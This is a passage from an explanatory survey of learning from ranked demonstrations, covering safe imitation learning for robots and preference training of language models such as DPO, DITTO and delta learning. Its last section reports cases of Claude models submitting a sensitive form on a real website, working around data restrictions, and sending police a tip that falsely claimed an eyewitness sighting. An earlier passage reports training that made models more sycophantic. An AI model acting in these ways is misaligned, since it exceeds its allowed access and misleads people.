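Safe demonstrations don't guarantee a safe policy. On Swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, but the policy's average cost was 59 against a limit of 20. Even the policy cloned from safe trajectories alone had an average cost of 37. Small copying errors can take a robot over a speed limit even when every recorded trajectory stays under it.

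The clip comparisons added little. A classifier trained only on the 200 answers kept 11 tasks within the limit, compared with 12 for the full method. The main benefit of the comparisons is leaving all 200 answers free for checking the selection. A program supplied both the comparisons and the answers, so the study didn't measure how accurately people would answer.

### Whole trajectories or single steps?

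Haroon and Fleming select whole trajectories because weighting single steps often failed, even with the exact cost function. In those tests, costs reached 235 on HalfCheetah and 169 on Ant, against a limit of 20. They say the method failed because safe behaviour often takes several steps. For example, a van may slow down before a junction and then turn. A policy that combines the fast approach from one journey with the sharp turn from another may crash, even though both journeys were safe. However, some settings of the single-step method worked on one navigation task, and SafeMIL did about equally well with either kind of weight on the two tasks where Burnwal and colleagues compared them.

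Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026), in *PREFINE*, do work with single steps, but they begin with a policy that already performs well and try to make it safer. They use 100 safe trajectories and 20 unsafe ones. For each state in a safe trajectory, the method treats the recorded action as better than one sampled from the current policy. For each state in an unsafe trajectory, it treats the recorded action as worse. It then adjusts the policy directly, without learning a reward or cost function, by increasing

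log [π(a⁺ | s) / π₀(a⁺ | s)] − log [π(a⁻ | s) / π₀(a⁻ | s)]

where a⁺ is the supposedly better action, a⁻ the worse one, and π₀ the original policy. An extra cloning term on the safe trajectories keeps the policy from forgetting the task. Without that term, costs fell but the return collapsed.

Many of these single-step comparisons are wrong, because a journey that ends in a crash also contains a lot of normal driving. By the paper's measure, 70% of the labels on HalfCheetah were contradictory early in training and 62% later. On Walker2d, the share fell from 54% to 38%. The method relies on the errors averaging out and on the cloning term to limit their effect.

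Verma and colleagues support PREFINE with experiments but don't prove that it is safe. The original policies exceeded the cost limit on all 12 tasks, by factors of 1.9 to 9.8. After PREFINE, only one policy still exceeded it, at 1.23 times the limit. However, the average normalised reward across the 12 tasks fell from 0.87 to 0.65, and on one task it fell from 0.95 to 0.41, so the paper's claim that the policies keep expert-level performance is too strong. Policies trained only by cloning the 100 safe trajectories exceeded the limit on six tasks, which again suggests that safe recordings alone don't guarantee a safe policy.

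### Keeping many possible rewards

T-REX learns one reward function, although many others fit the ranking about as well. Bayesian REX, introduced in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020), keeps a large sample of these functions. It first trains a network to summarise each game screen as 64 numbers, called features, and then defines each reward function as a weighted sum of those features.

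To collect the sample, the method repeatedly makes a small random change to the weights. It always keeps a change that makes the ranking more probable under the Bradley–Terry model, and sometimes keeps one that makes it less probable. The method adds up each demonstration's features only once, so a laptop can produce 100,000 reward functions from 66 comparisons in about five minutes, without any rollouts.

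The sampled reward functions give a range of predicted returns for any policy. The value 5% of the way up from the lowest return is a lower bound that 95% of the predicted returns exceed. Brown and colleagues calculated this bound for four partly trained policies in Beam Rider and for a policy that does nothing.

| Policy | Average predicted return | Lower bound | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 |
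| B | 22.7 | 11.9 | 703 |
| C | 45.5 | 24.9 | 1,829 |
| D | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |

The idle policy has the highest average return because most of the sampled reward functions give it a small reward for each of the 99,994 steps it survives. The lower bound shows that the policy is bad, because some reward functions that fit the ranking give it a very low score. In the driving game Enduro, the bound was also lowest for a player who deliberately rammed other cars.

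The bound can also reject a good policy. In Breakout, a policy that scored 401 had a bound of −370, while one that never released the ball had a bound of 1. The best demonstration scored only 32, so the ranking contained little evidence about skilled play. Brown and colleagues then ran each policy once, ranked the skilled run above all the demonstrations and the idle run below them, and repeated the calculation. The bounds changed to 289 for the skilled policy and −13.5 for the idle one. This corrected the error but required a new rollout of each policy and a new judgement of each run.

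The bound depends on the features as well as the ranking. If none of the 64 features responds to pedestrians, none of the 100,000 reward functions will penalize hitting them, and a policy that hits pedestrians can have a high lower bound. The bound is also in units of learned reward, so it can't show whether a policy stays within a cost limit.

### Surgery and other physical tasks

*Reward Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations with Applications in Surgical Electrocautery* (Karimi, Ho et al., 2024) applied T-REX to a surgical task. Electrocautery cuts tissue with an electrically heated tool. Using images from a depth camera, the robot had to find the point where a flap of tissue was attached to the surface below and move the tool there.

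Karimi and colleagues used a program to generate the poor demonstrations by moving a simulated arm partly at random, then ranked them with a hand-written reward for being close to an attachment point. Surgeons or other viewers could in principle do the ranking, since earlier studies found that untrained people's ratings of basic robotic surgery exercises agree closely with experts'. Karimi and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

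The policy's training rollouts ran in a simulator, with 450 robots practising in parallel. The policy reached the attachment point about 80% of the time, compared with almost 90% for a policy trained on the true reward. It outperformed a policy cloned from the same number of expert demonstrations.

The researchers then tested the policy on a real robot arm with pieces of beef muscle. Before each trial, the policy generated 200 possible paths, and the robot followed the one with the highest learned reward. The robot succeeded in five of seven trials. In the other two, it stopped just short of the right point, probably because real tissue looked different from the simulated tissue.

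This is a useful demonstration that a learned reward can transfer from a simulator to real tissue, but it is a long way from safe surgery. A hand-written routine performed the actual cutting. The reward used for ranking depended only on distance to the target, so it didn't penalise burning healthy tissue on the way.

SafeMIL, OSIL and PREFINE all use driving as a motivating example, but their experiments use simulated robots. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) tested offline safe imitation on a real mobile robot, which learned to navigate from recordings of people steering it. Instead of non-preferred trajectories, the method uses two kinds of demonstration, one safe but possibly slow and the other effective but possibly unsafe. The policy imitates the effective demonstrations as closely as it can while using only actions that the safe demonstrator might take in the same state.

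DexDICE substantially outperformed the baselines on the real robot. Seo and colleagues also prove that a policy that meets this restriction exactly will, with high probability, never enter an unsafe region. The trained policy meets it only approximately, because a classifier estimates which actions are safe.

### Testing a policy before anyone has run it

The costs reported for SafeMIL, OSIL, PREFINE and certified curation all come from running finished policies in a simulator. A company without an accurate simulator of its roads would have to judge a policy without such runs before first using it on the road.

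Developers could try to estimate a new driving policy's cost from old recordings by giving more weight to journeys that the policy would be more likely than the original driver to produce. A journey's weight is multiplied at every step, so if the new policy is 10% more likely than the driver to take each of 100 recorded actions, the weight is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. A few journeys then dominate the estimate, which also leaves out any manoeuvre that no driver tried. The recordings also need known costs, which methods that learn from ranked demonstrations were designed to do without.

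Bayesian REX needs the average feature totals of the policy it evaluates. These normally come from running the policy, and otherwise require an accurate model of the environment, so the method doesn't avoid the problem. Haroon and Fleming's certificate is available before any policy exists, but the Swimmer results show that a policy can be unsafe even when its training data meets the target.

Haroon and Fleming also certify finished policies by running them and recording whether each run goes over the limit. This gives a guarantee about the policy itself. On 10 of the 15 simulated tasks, they were able to certify the average cost in every repetition of training.

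Real trials provide direct evidence, but a small number of them shows little. Five successes in seven electrocautery trials are consistent with a true success rate from about 29% to 96%. To show with 95% confidence that a van collides on fewer than one journey in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 journeys without a collision, and would have to start counting again if it retrained the policy.

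## How is automatic ranking used to train language models?

Automatic ranking is much easier to use for text than for robots, because a language model can write thousands of bad answers without hurting anyone, while a van has to complete thousands of real journeys to show that it is safe. The language model is the policy, the user's prompt is the starting state, and an answer is a trajectory in which each action adds a word or part of a word. Generating one answer is a rollout.

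D-REX makes worse attempts by adding noise, while methods for language models usually get them from a smaller model, a worse prompt, or the model being trained.

### Fitting a reward model, or skipping it

*Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023) introduced ALMoST, an early method that works much like T-REX. It collects answers from language models of different sizes, with different prompts, and ranks them by rules of thumb. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (2023) describes one such rule, that larger models given more and better examples in their prompts probably give better answers. ALMoST fits a reward model to these rankings, uses it to produce good answers for a new model to copy, and then improves that model with reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model to Alpaca 55.0% of the time and to Dolly-v2 58.5% of the time.

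Most later methods train the policy directly on the ranked pairs. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains how Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a 2023 algorithm, avoids fitting a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning for language models usually maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the model as it was before this training. For any reward r, the best policy is then

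π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula compares two answers. DPO uses the remaining term in the loss in place of a reward network's output and trains the policy directly.

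Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer 20 times as likely as it was under the reference model and the rejected answer half as likely. Their implied rewards are 0.30 and −0.07, so P is 0.59, and further training will widen the gap. DPO can train on a fixed set of pairs, so it doesn't need the rollouts that T-REX uses in its final training. However, the reward implied by the policy can still be wrong.

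### Ranking a person's text above the model's

SPIN, from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (2024), ranks a demonstration above the model's own answer to the same prompt. It trains the model on these pairs, generates new answers with the improved model, and repeats. After one round, the model did about as well as one trained with DPO on 62,000 new preference pairs, and after two rounds it beat the DPO model on most benchmarks.

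SPIN uses thousands of demonstrations. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, designed DITTO for someone who can supply fewer than ten, such as a person who wants emails in their own style. It has four steps:

1. Briefly train the model to copy the demonstrations.
2. Generate several answers to each demonstration's prompt.
3. Rank the demonstrations above the current model's answers, those above the previous version's, and so on down to the earliest version's.
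4. Train the model with DPO on pairs from this ranking, then return to step 2.

In each batch, 70% of the pairs compare a demonstration with the current model's answer, 20% compare a demonstration with an earlier version's answer, and 10% compare answers from two versions of the model. Ranking the last group assumes that the model improves every round, much as ranking a learner's attempts by time assumes that the learner improves. But in one test, the second round was slightly worse than the first.

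Shaikh and colleagues trained models to imitate 20 authors, using seven texts from each. GPT-4 judged which of two outputs was closer to the author's writing. They also asked 16 people to supply four example emails each and then choose between new emails generated by different methods. The table shows how often each method won its comparisons.

| Method | 20 authors, GPT-4 judging | 16 users judging |
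|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 25.6% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4, user's own instructions | – | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, demonstrations in the prompt | 58.8% | 51.6% |
| Copying the demonstrations | 65.3% | 55.5% |
| SPIN | 56.8% | – |
| DITTO | 77.1% | 68.8% |

DITTO clearly matched people's writing better than copying did, using the same few texts. The paper also adapts the D-REX guarantee to show when DITTO must outperform the demonstrator. Nobody judged whether the outputs were better than the demonstrations in either test, so this prediction was not checked.

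On emails and blog posts, DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when it generated all its answers at the start instead of generating new ones during training. Removing the comparisons between versions of the model lowered the win rate to 68.1%, so the ranking of versions contributed little. Updating the reference model every round, as SPIN does, lowered it to 45.8%.

### Ranking a larger model's answers above a smaller model's

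DITTO needs demonstrations that are better than the model's own answers. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) showed that a model can improve even if both answers in each pair come from weaker models, as long as one is better than the other.

Geng and colleagues started with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a partly trained model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights). Its developers had continued training it on answers from much larger models, and had used GPT-4o to score those answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the answers with pairs from two small models, always ranking the larger model's answer higher. The model's benchmark results are averages over 11 benchmarks.

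| Training pairs | Preferred model's own score | Tülu's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion over 0.5 billion | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion over 1 billion | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion over 1.5 billion | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The best cheap dataset matched the original one. Simply copying answers helped only when they came from a model stronger than Tülu.

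Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a proof about simple classifiers. Each classifier is a direction in space, and the closer it is to the correct direction, the more accurate the classifier. Training on the pairs moves the student along the stronger teacher's direction minus the weaker teacher's. Errors the teachers share cancel out, and the remaining errors are mostly unrelated to the student's own if the space has many dimensions. For a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs would improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. But the proof assumes the teachers' errors are random, whereas two real language models may differ in consistent ways that have nothing to do with quality.

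The size of the quality gap between the paired models also matters. Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. Tülu improved more as the average gap in scores grew to about 0.55, after which the gains levelled off. Ranking the 72-billion-parameter model above the 14- or 32-billion one made Tülu worse, possibly because even the rejected answers were much better than its own. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) found that smaller models' rejected answers became less useful when researchers favoured those the model being trained was most likely to write itself.

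### When the larger model's answer isn't better

GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the Qwen pairs. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked the rule against known correct answers instead. The larger models were right more often, by 14 to 16 percentage points on search tasks and 6 to 8 on reasoning tasks. In most pairs, though, both answers were wrong, so they couldn't be ranked by correctness. Training the student on pairs from one family of search models lowered its score by 1.3 points on a question-answering benchmark.

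The correctness of final answers may matter less than one would expect. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, trained a model on pairs of worked solutions to maths problems. Its score rose from about 71.1% to 73.0% when the preferred solution was right and the rejected one wrong, but it also rose when the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one right. Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning provides much of the signal. However, solutions with wrong answers probably contain worse reasoning on average, so some of the gain may not depend on the ranking. In one of Geng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reversing the pairs turned a gain of 0.4 points into a loss of 0.7.

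A more serious problem is that larger models can be consistently worse in some respects. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model resists attempts to trick it into unsafe answers less well than the 1.5-billion-parameter one (57.6% against 71.1%). After training on pairs with the larger model's answer as the preferred one, Tülu's resistance fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. The larger Qwen model's weakness can't fully explain this drop, because resistance also fell to 82.0% with the Llama pairs, even though the larger Llama model is more resistant than the smaller one. Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts are partly responsible.

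Olmo 3, an openly released model, learned from 125,000 pairs that rank a response from Qwen3-32B above one from Qwen3-0.6B, along with a similar number of pairs judged by GPT-4.1. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. Qwen3-32B does this 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Olmo 3's rate rose from 12% to 32% during its DPO training.

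Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed, so the ranking was responsible even though the answers looked harmless. The researchers found only 11 examples in the whole dataset in which a user corrected a fact, and the model never wrongly gave in. Filtering out up to 60,000 suspect examples had little effect, so developers probably can't fix the problem by deleting a few bad pairs.

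### When length and style predict the label

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a single feature predicts which answer has the "preferred" label. If the larger model's answers have the feature with probability p₁ and the smaller model's with probability p₂, a rule that uses only this feature is right with probability

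½ + ½ |p₁ − p₂|

Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. Looking only for bullet points then identifies the preferred answer 75% of the time. If the larger model is correct 70% of the time and the smaller one 50%, looking only at correctness identifies it 60% of the time. DPO can therefore lower its loss more by teaching bullet points than by teaching correctness, and adding more pairs from the same two models won't change this.

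Length was often a strong clue in the pairs that Curci and colleagues studied:

| Source of pairs | Preferred answer is longer | Median difference in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55% | 64 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion over 0.6 billion | 82% | 510 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion over 9 billion | 87% | 723 |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion over 1 billion | 48% | 0 |

The OLMo 2 answers differed in style instead. On school maths problems, a classifier that used only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, scored a random preferred answer above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one OLMo 2 pair and every time for another pair of models.

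Geng and colleagues showed how far DPO can exaggerate such a difference. They trained a model that normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two. It then wrote 81.1 headings on average and turned almost every word into a heading, extrapolating style instead of quality.

Curci and colleagues found that single-pair data consistently did worse than judged data from many models. For one small OLMo 2 model, the judged data raised the average score by 4.8 points, while the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.1 on average. This conflicts with the Tülu result, and length doesn't fully explain the conflict, because the OLMo 2 pairs also did badly. The two studies used different prompts and mostly different models. Curci and colleagues didn't alter the style of the answers to test its effect directly.

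They tested whether drawing answers from nine models, ranked in three tiers by benchmark scores, would make style a less reliable clue. This raised the average gain for three of four students, for example from 0.8 to 2.0 points for a small Gemma model, but all four remained well below the results with judged data. *Olmo 3* (2025) dealt with length more directly by filtering the conversational part of its data to limit the length difference within each pair to 100 tokens (words or parts of words).

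Another way to reduce differences in style is to have one model write both answers, with a better prompt for one of them. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) uses this method on a Hebrew–English model that switched language after reading a long web page in the other language. The developers generated the preferred answers with an added instruction to reply in the right language, then deleted the instruction from the training pairs so that DPO could teach the model to do this without being told. The label is fairly reliable here because the instruction targets exactly the behaviour they want.

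*G-Zero* (2026) applies a similar idea to harder questions by giving the model a hint and then training it to answer as if it had the hint. It favours pairs where the hint makes less difference, because the model learns little from very easy comparisons and they can pull it too far from the reference model. A hint could make answers longer as well as better, so using a single model doesn't remove every misleading clue.

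### When a rollout can do harm

Rollouts can be unsafe when a language model agent can use a web browser or run commands, because its actions can affect other people. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from October and earlier in which Claude models submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which a model sent a police department a tip about a homicide and wrote that it had seen someone matching the description. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases minimal, but it has restricted some internet access during testing.

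Ranking agents by size would carry a similar risk, although those runs were not part of an automatic ranking method. Developers would have to run a weaker agent on purpose, as with D-REX's noisy van. They could run both agents on copies of real websites. They could also rank existing records, as the earlier study of business software agents did, and train on those pairs with DPO. That would avoid new runs during training, but DITTO's results suggest it could make the training less effective.
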